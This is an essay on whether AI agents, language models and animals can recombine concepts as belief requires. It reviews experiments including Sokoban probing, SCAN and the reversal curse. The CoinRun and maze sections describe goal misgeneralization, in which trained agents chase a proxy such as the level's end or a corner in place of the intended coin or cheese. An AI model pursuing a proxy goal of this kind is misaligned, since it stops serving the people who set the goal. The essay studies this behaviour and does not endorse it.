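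Unlike a neural network, the agent has only one clip active at a time and a separate clip for each label, so its representations can't become entangled. Its designers also set aside a layer for labels and gave it nine clips, exactly as many as there were values to represent. In preliminary tests, fewer clips made it much harder for the agent to form the right labels, while more clips only slowed it down a little. Eva and colleagues say that their approach depended crucially on this extra layer, though they have not proved that every such agent needs one. The study therefore shows that reward can turn empty slots into reusable labels, but a neural network usually has no slots reserved for this purpose.

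### Commands that a network has never followed

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, tested a fairly standard neural network that controlled an agent in a simulated room. The network received the view from the agent's position and a command such as "lift a pencil", then chose from 26 actions for moving, looking and handling objects. It received a reward for carrying out the command with the right object.

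In the first experiment, the researchers trained the agent to find every object in a set but to lift only some of them. When they told it to lift the others, it did so almost perfectly. In the second, it learned to lift every object but to put only some of them on a bed or a tray. It then put the remaining objects in the right place over 90 per cent of the time, without further training.

The agent knew the object and the verb in each of these held-out combinations but had never had to act on them together. Hill and colleagues point out that lifting in their simulation hardly depends on an object's shape. The agent could therefore go to whatever the noun named and then do whatever the verb required. But this still reuses two abilities, which would count in the agent's favour on Evans's view.

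The agent found it harder to learn the word "not". Hill and colleagues put two objects in the room and gave commands such as "find a box" or "find not a box". They trained the agent on negative commands for 6, 40 or 100 objects, then tested it on negative commands for other objects that it already knew how to find:

| Objects in negative commands during training | Accuracy on those commands | Accuracy on held-out negative commands |
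|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

With only two objects to choose from, guessing would give 50 per cent. The agent trained on six objects did worse on new commands, because it tended to go to the object it was told to avoid. The researchers suspect that it had learned to treat "not a box" as a name for the other five objects. It followed the familiar commands perfectly, so someone who checked only those would have credited it with a concept of negation. Agents trained on more objects made slightly more mistakes on familiar commands but far fewer on new ones.

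The agent's success also depended on its surroundings. In a smaller version of the putting task, with three objects for training and seven for testing, it succeeded 63 per cent of the time in the three-dimensional room but only 40 per cent in a flat grid seen from above. When the view of the grid moved with the agent, its success rose to 60 per cent. In another task, an agent that could move around identified every held-out combination of a colour and a shape, while a nearly identical network that only classified still pictures identified 80 per cent.

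Wasserman suggested that animals might grasp relations better if they had the right experiences, and these results show that experience can make a large difference to an artificial agent. They also make it hard to say that a kind of network can or cannot satisfy the generality constraint. Hill and colleagues deny that their agent shows "complete systematicity", and it clearly fails the strong version of the constraint. It satisfies the weak version, since it can use the same verb with many objects and the same object with several verbs.

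### Running past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before.

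The agent had seen coins and had been in the middle of levels, but it had never come across a coin in the middle of a level. It may have been unable to represent this combination, or it may have represented the coin there and not wanted it. The coin had always been at the end of the level, so the agent could earn every reward by going right. For the same reason, a success semanticist who watched only its training couldn't tell whether it wanted the coin or the end of the level.

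Langosco and colleagues looked for further evidence in the part of the agent that estimates future reward. Its estimates rose sharply near the end wall, but the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it reached it, even though its estimate of future reward was highest just before the wall. Its actions and its estimates therefore depended on different things, and neither seemed to depend much on the coin. But a network can represent something without that representation affecting its actions or its reward estimates.

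An agent that isn't looking for the coin will still bump into it fairly often. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent with the usual training got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests the trained agent may simply have been better at staying alive.

More varied training largely solves the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of Langosco's training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in the level. This is better evidence of recombination, because once the variation had separated the coin from the wall, the agent could pursue coins in parts of the level where it had never found one.

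Langosco's team also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. The agent could evidently respond to yellow in something other than a line, but we can't infer that it could combine yellow with whatever else it knew.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments have produced both very good and very bad results. In *Human-like compositional learning of visually-grounded concepts using synthetic environments* (2025), reward-trained agents followed instructions that combined a shape with a determiner or a preposition. Their training included all the words but only some of the pairings. The researchers stopped training when the agents succeeded 80 per cent of the time, and the agents then did almost as well on the held-out pairings, succeeding at least 76 per cent of the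 time.

The same agents scored 53 per cent in an environment with 160,000 possible instructions. They had 2.97 million episodes of training there, enough for each instruction to come up about 19 times, so we can't tell from this figure how well they coped with new instructions.

By contrast, *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) reports that a robot policy called SmolVLA failed to recombine what it had learned. The policy had to pick up objects from different regions of a workspace. It had seen every object and every region in training, but not every pairing. It succeeded 44 per cent of the time on familiar pairings and never on held-out ones. On familiar pairings it always reached for the right object, so it had apparently learned where each object tended to be, much as the CoinRun agent learned where to find the coin.

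SmolVLA is a vision-language-action model. Such models usually learn by copying demonstrations, so its failure may be little evidence about policies trained by reward. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) notes that vision-language-action models can also struggle to combine skills they have already learned. Training by reward may help. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) found that language models rewarded for their final answers handled new combinations better than models that learned by imitation, which relied too much on common combinations.

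Policies also do better if their designers build in some structure. *Hierarchical Entity-centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion* (2026) describes an agent that represents each object separately. It can handle more objects than it met in training, though its success declines as the number grows. The structure can also be learned. *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control* (2025) reports that a network that learned how to combine the parts of a task succeeded about twice as often on robot tasks kept out of training as a network with a hand-built arrangement of parts.

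*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested agents on 32 simplified variations of 17 Atari games they had learned to play. Every agent did significantly worse overall on the simplified versions. Even SCoBots, agents that base their decisions on a layer of human-readable concepts, dropped by 20 per cent, the smallest decline. Their smaller drop fits with Ried's finding that a layer for labels helps an agent deal with new cases.

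A policy can also do well on new problems without recombining what it represents. *Tropical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains policies on solutions assembled from fragments of separate attempts, then tests them on new puzzles. It doesn't claim that the policies can handle new kinds of combination, and leaves that test for later. A new maze may contain only familiar pairings of features, so solving it is weaker evidence of recombination than following a command like "put the pencil on the bed" for the first time.

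Researchers also mean different things by recombination. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) distinguishes new combinations of features in familiar objects from new combinations of objects, and notes that few studies have tested the second. In *Temporal Representation Alignment* (2025), agents had to join separately learned stretches of behaviour into a longer route, and succeeded 60.7 per cent of the time in a medium-sized maze and 12.8 per cent in a large one. An agent could do this well without being able to represent an object separately from its colour or location.

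### Why decoding a feature is not enough

We might try to settle the matter by looking for concepts inside the policy, usually with a linear probe. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers adjust the weights until the sum indicates whether some feature is present, such as a box being hot. If the probe works on new examples, they say they can decode the feature from the network.

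The two robots that look after boxes show why this isn't enough. Suppose the list robot has one unit for each of its 20 beliefs and the parts robot has one unit for each of its nine parts. A probe can decode heat from the list robot by giving a weight of 1 to the four units for "A is hot", "B is hot", "C is hot" and "D is hot", and 0 to the rest. The total is 1 whenever the robot believes that one of the boxes is hot. The probe works perfectly, but the robot has four separate states and no reusable part for heat.

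A better test is to fit the probe on boxes A, B and C and then try it on D. In the list robot, the unit for "D is hot" gets a weight of 0, so the probe fails on D. In the parts robot, the probe uses the one unit for heat, so it works on D too.

Even then, we would know only that *we* can read the feature in the same way for every box, not that the robot does. To find out what the robot uses, we have to intervene, for example by adding the pattern for heat to its activations while it is dealing with D and seeing whether it reaches for its padded grips. But it matters where we got the pattern:

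| Test | List robot | Parts robot |
|---|---|---|
| Decode heat for D with a probe fitted on all four boxes | Works | Works |
| Decode heat for D with a probe fitted on A, B and C | Fails | Works |
| Add the pattern for heat from all four boxes while the robot handles D | Treats D as hot | Treats D as hot |
| Add the pattern for heat from A, B and C while the robot handles D | Doesn't treat D as hot | Treats D as hot |

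The robots behave differently only when we leave D out. Decoding can show that information about a feature is present, and intervention can show that the information affects what the policy does. To show that the policy can reuse the feature, we need to train it on some combinations that include the feature and test it on another that it hasn't seen.

### Changing a policy's plans

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used both decoding and intervention to study a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The network is model-free, meaning that its designers did not give it a model for predicting the results of its actions, but Bush and colleagues suspected that it planned ahead. For each square of the board, they looked for information in the network about whether the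 agent would later push a box off that square and in which direction. They did the same for the agent's own movements.

Probes predicted these future moves far better from the network's activations than similar probes did from the board. The researchers then built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. When they did this in the last of the network's three layers, the agent walked the long route in 98.8 per cent of cases and pushed the box along it in 80.6 per cent. Patterns from random probes had the same effect in only 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of cases, respectively.

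This is strong evidence that the patterns guide what the agent does. There is also some evidence of shared parts, because the pattern for a direction is the same whichever square the researchers add it to. Five patterns, four for the directions and one for "never", can combine with 64 squares. But much of this generality comes from the network's convolutional design, which applies the same weights at every position on the board. The agent also trained on 250 million moves, so it had presumably met nearly every pairing of square and direction that the game allows.

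Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, came closer to intervening on a held-out combination. They studied a policy that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the five-by-five area in the top right-hand corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the policy sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

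About halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels (grids of activations) that tracked the cheese wherever it was in the maze. This supports the more generous interpretation of the CoinRun agent, because it shows that a policy can represent an object in a new place and still go to the old place.

The researchers then raised a single activation, out of 32,768, at a position where there was no cheese. The policy often went there, even when the position was far from the corner where it had trained. But they couldn't direct it to every part of the maze, and steering became harder the further the target was from the path to the top right. Real cheese attracted the policy more strongly than changing all 11 channels did, so the network probably had other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had not found.

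The Sokoban and maze experiments have an advantage over any we can do with a chicken or a baboon, because researchers can put a network into a new state directly instead of giving it evidence and seeing what it comes to believe. This still wouldn't meet Camp's requirement of stimulus-independence, because the prompt for the thought comes from outside the network, from the researchers instead of its surroundings.

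Interventions can also mislead. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) showed that common methods often push a network into states that do not normally occur, so its behaviour may tell us little about how it usually works. This worry applies to Mini and colleagues' result because they chose the size of their change by trying several values. Removing a feature is no better as a test of recombination. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026), switching off certain features made a reward-trained language model fail over 40 per cent of the questions it had previously answered correctly on two tests. The model evidently needed those features, but it might have needed them only in familiar combinations.

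A more decisive experiment would hold out a pairing in training and then intervene on one of its parts. Suppose a policy learns to fetch red balls, blue balls and blue keys, but never sees a red key. Researchers could find its pattern for red using only the balls. They could then show it a blue key, replace the pattern for blue with the pattern for red, and ask it to fetch something red. They would also test it with a real red key:

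- If the policy fetches the key in both cases, it probably uses one representation of red for balls and keys.
- If it fetches only the real red key, it may represent red in a different way for keys, like the imaginary bee with two ways of representing yellow.
- If it fetches the key only after the intervention, it can use the combination but fails to form it from what it sees.
- If it fetches the key in neither case, its ability to deal with red things may not extend beyond balls.

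## Do language models recombine concepts reliably?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a text. Companies usually train it further to follow instructions. It can respond sensibly to sentences that nobody has written before, which looks like recombination, but its training text is so large that researchers rarely know which combinations are new to it. Excluding a combination such as "red key" is easy in a small simulated world but hard in text from the internet.

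For this reason, the clearest tests use small artificial languages in which researchers decide exactly what the network sees.

### "Jump twice"

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) built 20,910 commands from 13 words and trained recurrent networks to translate them into actions. "Jump left", for example, means turning left and then jumping. Recurrent networks are an older design that reads a command one word at a time.

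After training on a random 80 per cent of the commands, the best network got 99.8 per cent of the others right. Lake and Baroni then made the test harder. They trained networks on every command for the other actions, such as "walk twice", but showed them "jump" only on its own. Somebody who understands "jump" and "walk twice" should also understand "jump twice". The best network got just 1.2 per cent of the new "jump" commands right. It improved once its training included some longer commands with "jump":

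| Different longer "jump" commands in training | Accuracy on the remaining ones |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% |
| 8 | 38.3% |
| 16 | 77.8% |
| 32 | 88.4% |

This may not violate the generality constraint, which applies only to concepts a thinker already has, because the network may have had no concept of jumping. In one of the networks, the pattern for "run" was similar to those for "look" and "walk" (0.73 and 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match), but the closest match to the pattern for "jump" scored only 0.15. The network had probably learned a response to the word "jump" without learning that one can jump twice or to the left.

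Networks did much better with "turn left". Even when their training included this command only on its own, they got about 90 per cent of the longer commands right, probably because commands such as "walk left" had often required them to turn left. But one network could follow "jump right and turn left twice" and not "jump right and turn left". It is hard to imagine a person who understood the first and not the second, so even 90 per cent accuracy on new combinations doesn't guarantee that a network combines commands the way we would.

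In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, the same researchers, Lake and Baroni (2023), tried to train a transformer to recombine words by giving it a stream of tasks, each with its own rules for combining them. Transformers are the design behind today's language models. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that the network was as accurate as people on new instructions and made similar mistakes.

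They also report that critics found it brittle. It failed when an instruction required more repetitions than its training had included, and its success depended on which label was paired with which meaning. The first failure matters less here, because Evans's constraint is about exchanging one concept for another within a thought, not about building longer thoughts. The second is more worrying, because if a person can think of things as red, it shouldn't matter what word we teach them for it.

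The same distinction applies to transformers that have had no special training in recombination. According to Millière and Buckner, these get almost everything right when a test puts familiar words into familiar kinds of sentence, but fail almost completely when it requires a new kind of sentence, such as one with more phrases nested inside each other. Some of these failures may be due to quirks in the tests, since models improved a good deal when researchers removed misleading patterns from the training data. The thought that *a* is *G* has the same structure as the thought that *a* is *F*, so the success with familiar kinds of sentence bears most directly on the constraint.

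### The reversal curse

GPT-4, a language model from 2023, could say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but it couldn't name Tom Cruise when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of GPT-4 on 1,000 celebrities. The model named a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but when given the parent's name it identified the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time, even though a question counted as answered if one of ten attempts succeeded.

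The model's training data might have contained more sentences that put the celebrity first, so Berglund and colleagues controlled for this by training GPT-3 on invented facts, each in 30 wordings. After training on sentences such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", the model could name the person from the description 96.7 per cent of the time, but could give the description from the name only 0.1 per cent of the time. After training on sentences that put the name first, it gave the correct description from the name 50 per cent of the time and the correct name from the description 0 per cent of the time. In the latter test, it assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

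People often cite the reversal curse, in which models trained on "A is B" tend not to learn that B is A, as evidence that language models can't recombine what they know. It is weak evidence, because the generality constraint concerns which thoughts someone can entertain, not which they know to be true. Berglund and colleagues found that if "A is B" appears in the prompt, GPT-4 can work out that B is A "perfectly well". So it can form the reversed thought, but often can't retrieve it from what it learned in training.

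It is also doubtful that the reversed sentence expresses a new thought. "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'" and "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne" are true in the same possible circumstances, so on Stalnaker's view they have the same content. By contrast, "John loves the girl" can be true when "the girl loves John" is false.

The reversal curse is more of a problem for flexible use. Whatever GPT-3 stored about Hawthorne helped it answer one question but didn't help at all with another that depends on the same fact. A success semanticist should hesitate to call such a state a belief that Hawthorne composed the piece, for much the same reason that Evans hesitated to attribute a belief to the rat. People have milder versions of the problem, such as understanding a foreign word but being unable to produce it when they need it.

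The failure isn't inevitable in a neural network. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which predicts the next word, with GLM, which learns by filling in missing stretches of text. On one test of reversal, Llama scored 0 per cent and GLM about 80 per cent. Training Llama differently raised its accuracy by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) successfully used a simpler remedy, training the model on each text backwards as well as forwards while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact.

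It is unclear how far the failure persists in 2026 models. Many of them write out their reasoning before they answer, which may help them get around the problem without fixing it. A model that couldn't recall Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son directly could list some actors, recall their mothers and notice the match, because models can reverse a fact once it is in their context.

### Which one is hot?

A model that reads "the box is hot and the jar is wet" has to track which property belongs to which thing, a task researchers call binding. Tracking who loves whom is the same kind of problem, and Smolensky's networks solved it by multiplication.

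Language models seem to have found a way to do it by addition. Millière and Buckner describe work by Feng and Steinhardt, who found in 2023 that models add the same tag to the pattern for a thing and the pattern for its property:

- box + tag 1, hot + tag 1
- jar + tag 2, wet + tag 2

When the model is asked about the jar, it can look for the property with the jar's tag. Tag 1 isn't specific to boxes or heat, so it could also link the box to wetness. Like the parts robot, a model that works this way doesn't need to store a separate state for every pairing.

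This is better evidence about Evans's constraint than either the "jump" test or the reversal curse. The model binds heat to the box because a sentence describes the box as hot, whether or not the box exists, and that is close to what philosophers mean by entertaining a thought. But Feng and Steinhardt found the tags on particular tasks, and we don't know how much of a model's behavior depends on them. Research from 2025 found related mechanisms in transformers trained on artificial data, including one that learned to use its activations as a memory for looking things up. Millière and Buckner conclude that transformers can learn systematic operations on patterns with hidden compositional structure, but they leave open whether this amounts to a language of thought.

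A model needs parts it can reuse as well as a way to bind them. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a well-known candidate for such a part, a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet that stands for the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern became active for descriptions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When researchers amplified it, the model's answers mentioned the bridge whatever the topic, and one gave the bridge as the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

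So one representation of the bridge can affect what the model says about almost anything, including in combinations that Evans would have exempted from the generality constraint as category mistakes. The McDonald's answer doesn't show that the model had a thought about eating the bridge, since such a strong intervention may just have made it keep mentioning the bridge. The pattern's ordinary behaviour is more persuasive, because it responds to the same bridge across very different inputs.

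Beckmann and Queloz compare such patterns to concepts, and the links between them to knowledge of particular facts. But they think language models remain radically different from people, because a model may use several mechanisms in parallel for what looks like one task. If so, we can't assume that it uses the same ability each time it thinks of something as hot.

### Easy questions, asked again and again

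Even a model with the right abilities may not use them every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. For one question, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must say how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8 per cent. Across all 18 models, the gap between a model's best performance and its consistent performance ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

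A drop from about 97 to 86 per cent sounds worse than it is. Suppose a model gets each question right 97 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent. The chance of four correct answers in a row is then

0.97<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.89

and the chance of sixteen in a row is only about 0.61. A strict score therefore falls quickly even when mistakes are rare. The five best models also solved every family when Kelly and colleagues gave them credit for succeeding at least once in several tries, so they seem to have had the abilities they sometimes failed to use. A person who occasionally says "left" and means "right" still has both concepts.

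A model that always succeeded with one variant and always failed with another would have a more serious problem, because its ability would seem to be tied to a particular wording or picture. The score for whole families counts both kinds of failure, so we can't use it to distinguish them.

There are two further reasons not to treat the exam as a test of recombination. Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so it exaggerates how often models fail at easy questions in general. Also, 73 per cent of the wrong answers involved visual perception. In another question, the model has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. A model that gets this wrong may have bound the colours to the wrong letters, or may only have failed to see the sign clearly.

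### Queloz's harder challenge

The philosopher Matthieu Queloz thinks that the debate since Fodor and Pylyshyn has concentrated on too easy a problem. Queloz (2025), in *Explainability Through Systematicity*, distinguishes four things that people may mean by "the systematicity of thought":

- *A pattern in what thinkers can do.* This is Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense.
- *The structure inside a thought.* This is what Evans's constraint is about.
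- *The structure of a whole body of thought.* Many thoughts may fit together well or badly, so this kind of systematicity comes in degrees.
- *An ideal for thinking.* Thinkers should try to make their thoughts fit together, even if they never fully succeed.

Queloz lists five ways a body of thought can be systematic: it contains no contradictions, its parts support each other, it leaves no important gaps, it brings particular claims under general principles, and it does not need too many principles. The "hard systematicity challenge" is to build networks that work toward all five. In 2025, he judged that language models had not yet met this challenge.

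Some of Queloz's evidence is dated. He quotes Cameron Buckner on how models wander incoherently in long conversations, but Buckner was writing about models of GPT-3's generation, and Queloz accepts that later ones are much more systematic. He also objects that a model may assert something in one conversation and contradict it in the next. Whether that makes the model inconsistent depends partly on what we count as the thinker. If each conversation is a separate thinker, the contradiction is just a disagreement between two thinkers.

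Survey results are mixed. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares people with models that stand in for them in social research. One model, Scout, gave the same answer to a repeated question about 93 per cent of the time, but gave contradictory answers to opposing personality questions about 21 per cent of the time, more often than people did. On another set of questions, people gave matching answers to different wordings about 85 per cent of the time, Scout about 90, and eight other models 100. So a model can be more consistent than people when a question is reworded and still contradict itself more often on opposing questions. But Scout is meant to imitate survey respondents, so its contradictions may be weak evidence about other models.

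For Queloz, a model can strive for systematicity without achieving it. It need only tend to produce consistent output and to correct inconsistencies when they arise, and the correction can be a response to outside feedback. This makes the challenge easier to meet than it first appears. Kelly and colleagues mention the formally verified work that AI systems have done on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. A proof of this kind is a long chain of claims, and the computer program that checks it rejects any step that doesn't follow. An agent that keeps revising its proof until the checker accepts it is striving for consistency in Queloz's sense, at least within mathematics, though few other subjects have such a checker.

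Queloz's ideal is not a stronger version of the generality constraint. The list robot could hold twenty consistent beliefs and be unable to recombine any of them, while a thinker who can form every combination has more opportunities to contradict itself. But the ideal does matter for belief. Queloz borrows Bernard Williams's observation that if someone's opinions change too often, and for no reason in the world around them, we stop regarding those opinions as beliefs and start to see them as something more like moods. A success semanticist can explain this by saying that a state gets its content from the success of the actions it guides, so it has to last long enough to guide some.

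### Is AI still too narrow to have beliefs?

In 2021, Nye and Yoldas thought it extremely unlikely that any AI system had beliefs, because each could do only a narrow range of tasks. This is no longer a good reason. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2. Most of the model's work still falls short of the professional standard, but an agent that attempts such varied projects is not narrow in the way a chess program is.

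Nye and Yoldas require that the *same* representations and goals combine with many others, so performing a wide range of tasks isn't enough. A company could put a thousand narrow programs in one box, and the box would do many tasks even though no state inside it had more than one use. The Golden Gate Bridge pattern suggests that language models have representations with many uses, but the reversal curse shows that some of what they store has surprisingly few.

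Goals are harder to assess. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have robust internal representations of the world, but that it is an open question whether they have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. They find the behaviour of models in games suggestive but not decisive. Agents that complete a whole project are better evidence than a few moves in a game, because they have to keep one aim while trying different ways to achieve it. They also have to represent a product that doesn't exist yet, which is the kind of thinking Camp associated with her middle grade of concepts.

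Whyte's definition S, which Nye and Yoldas adopt, raises a more specific difficulty. It requires success both to end a desire's influence and to strengthen whatever led to that success. An agent that finishes a project stops working on it, but its weights usually stay the same while people are using it, so succeeding once need not make it more likely to repeat what worked. Training by reward does strengthen successful behaviour, so an agent may come closer to satisfying S in training than in use. Someone who thinks an adult could keep her desires after losing the ability to learn will see this as an objection to S, not as evidence that the agent lacks desires.

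## Is partial recombination enough for belief?

Bees, baboons and language models seem to recombine some of what they represent, but nobody has shown that any of them can form every combination that makes sense. Some philosophers would deny them beliefs. Others grant them a simpler kind of belief, or treat belief as a matter of degree. Most of these philosophers had animals in mind, so we also need to check what their views imply about machines and people.

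### Denying belief altogether

A dog chases a squirrel and barks up a tree. Donald Davidson thought it was a mistake to say that the dog believes the squirrel is up there, however natural that seems. Starzak and Newen explain his reasoning in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*. My belief that a squirrel is in the tree gets its content from my other beliefs, such as that squirrels are small furry animals and that trees are plants. If I had too few of these beliefs, or too many were false, my belief would no longer be about squirrels. Davidson concluded that a believer needs endless true beliefs, which nobody thinks a dog has.

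Davidson's test is not an objection to partial recombination, since the parts robot can recombine all nine of its parts and still fails because it knows so little about boxes. A language model can produce indefinitely many true sentences about squirrels. Davidson also held that a believer must be able to interpret what others say, which a language model at least appears to do. These two requirements are therefore harder for the dog to meet than for the language model. To deny that the model has beliefs, a follower of Davidson would have to rely on something else, such as his view that content depends on contact with a world we share with other speakers.

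John McDowell held that a believer must appreciate that one thing is a reason for another. Carruthers replies that most people will happily say an ape thinks there are termites in a mound, whatever they think about its grasp of reasons. This is some evidence about what "belief" ordinarily means, but people also say that a phone thinks it is in Paris. McDowell's requirement is hard to apply to language models, because they can state and criticise reasons, but we can't tell from this whether they appreciate them.

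Stephen Stich had a milder worry than Davidson's. He thought that animals may have beliefs, but that they share so little of our background that we can't say what those beliefs are. Carruthers answers that Einstein may have had thoughts nobody else could think, and they would still have been thoughts. We can also describe an ape's belief from the outside, by saying *of* the termites in the mound that the ape believes they are there. Starzak and Newen add that no two people share all their background beliefs, so if exact agreement were necessary, we couldn't say what other people believe either.

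### Thirty-eight pecks and forty

Jacob Beck accepts that animals have thoughts but denies that all of these thoughts are made of concepts. His main example, in *The Generality Constraint and the Structure of Thought* (2012), is the ability to estimate numbers without counting, which people share with many other animals. The estimates become less exact as the numbers grow, so how easily an animal can tell two numbers apart depends on their ratio. Telling 40 from 50 is about as easy as telling 4 from 5.

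A common model assumes that an animal's estimates of a number *n* vary around *n* with a standard deviation of *w* × *n*, where *w* measures how imprecise the animal is. The chance that it correctly picks the larger of *a* and *b*, if *b* is larger, is then

Φ((*b* − *a*) / (*w*√(*a*<sup>2</sup> + *b*<sup>2</sup>)))

where Φ(*z*) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. For a pigeon with *w* = 0.15, this gives:

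| Numbers of pecks | Ratio | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| 38 and 50 | 0.76 | 90% |
| 40 and 50 | 0.80 | 85% |
| 38 and 40 | 0.95 | 60% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent. On Beck's view, such a pigeon can think that 38 pecks are fewer than 50 and that 40 pecks are fewer than 50, but not that 38 pecks are fewer than 40. It seems to have all the parts of the third thought but be unable to combine them, which would violate the generality constraint.

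Gray (2014), in *Counting-Ish Creatures and Conceptual Content*, replies that animals could have vaguer concepts, such as 38ish and 40ish. Suppose that each concept covers 10 per cent on either side of its number, so 38ish runs from 34.2 to 41.8, 40ish from 36 to 44, and 50ish from 45 to 55, and that one is less than another only if its whole range is lower. Then 38ish and 40ish are both less than 50ish, but 38ish is not less than 40ish. On this account, the pigeon can think that 38ish is less than 40ish, but the thought is false.

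Gray's account fits best if animals treat close numbers as the same. But the pigeon in the table does slightly better than chance with 38 and 40, so some information about the difference must affect its choice. This is awkward for Gray unless the ranges have blurred edges. It is also awkward for Beck, because the pigeon would need only more precise representations to do better, not a new way of combining them. If it could average 25 independent estimates of each number, its errors would be a fifth as large and it would choose correctly 89 per cent of the time.

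Beck could answer that the imprecision is built into the bird's number representations, so more practice would never give it an exact thought about 38. But then it is doubtful that the bird has a concept of exactly 38, and without one it doesn't violate the constraint.

The same pattern of errors could occur in a robot that stores whole numbers exactly but has to estimate them from blurred pictures, or in a person who glances at two jars holding 38 and 40 sweets. The person can go on to count the sweets, which is a real advantage over the pigeon. But the person's judgment, formed at a glance, that one jar *looks* fuller is surely a belief.

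### Thinking in maps

Elisabeth Camp proposed maps as another format for thought in *Thinking with Maps* (2007). We can recombine the marks on a map. Anyone who can draw a map with the pond north of the oak can also draw one with the oak north of the pond. With five marks and a hundred positions, there are 500 ways to place a single mark.

Maps are also easier to update than lists of sentences. There are ten distances between five landmarks. If one landmark moves, a thinker who stores each distance as a separate sentence may have to correct four sentences, whereas a thinker with a map only has to move one mark.

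An ordinary map can't easily show that the food is either by the pond or by the oak, or that every feeder is empty. It also can't show that the pond is older than the oak without a special notation for age. An animal that thought only in maps could therefore form some kinds of thought freely and others not at all.

A map of this sort would explain how recruited bees find food from an unfamiliar starting point. The network that plays Sokoban has something similar, since it represents its future moves square by square. The parts of both representations can recombine, so to deny that the bee or the network has beliefs, we would have to say that thoughts about where things are, or where they will go, cover too narrow a range. This seems a poor reason on its own, because a person's belief that the kitchen is next to the hall would still be a belief if she stored it as part of a map.

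### Rational in one setting and not in another

Susan Hurley argued in *Animal action in the space of reasons* (2003) that animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality". By this she meant that an animal can act for reasons in one kind of situation without being able to reason in the same way in others.

One example is Sheba, a chimpanzee studied by the psychologist Sarah Boysen. Sheba chose between two dishes of sweets by pointing. Another chimpanzee got the sweets in the dish she pointed to, and Sheba got those in the other dish. She kept pointing to the larger amount, so she got the smaller one. Boysen then replaced the sweets with numerals from 1 to 4, which Sheba had already learned. Without further training, Sheba chose the smaller numeral well above chance, but she went back to pointing to the larger amount when the sweets returned.

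Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, prefers the explanation that the numerals made the reasoning available to Sheba. Alternatively, Sheba may already have understood the rule but been unable to stop herself from pointing at a big pile of sweets. In a later experiment, five chimpanzees had to choose between a numeral and a dish of real sweets. If self-control were the only problem, the sweets should have been especially tempting beside a numeral, but three of the five did as well as they had with two numerals. Of the other two, one favoured the sweets and one the numerals. Five animals are too few to settle much, and Hurley doesn't rest the general argument on this experiment.

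Rats are a clearer case because the same rat can seem to know something for one purpose but not for another. Dickinson's rats had to taste a food again before they stopped working for it. But when sugar has made rats sick, they immediately become less likely to approach the place where it arrives. The reverse happens when experimenters change what the rats' actions achieve. Rats press a lever less once it stops producing food, but they keep approaching the food's usual place even when doing so keeps the food from coming.

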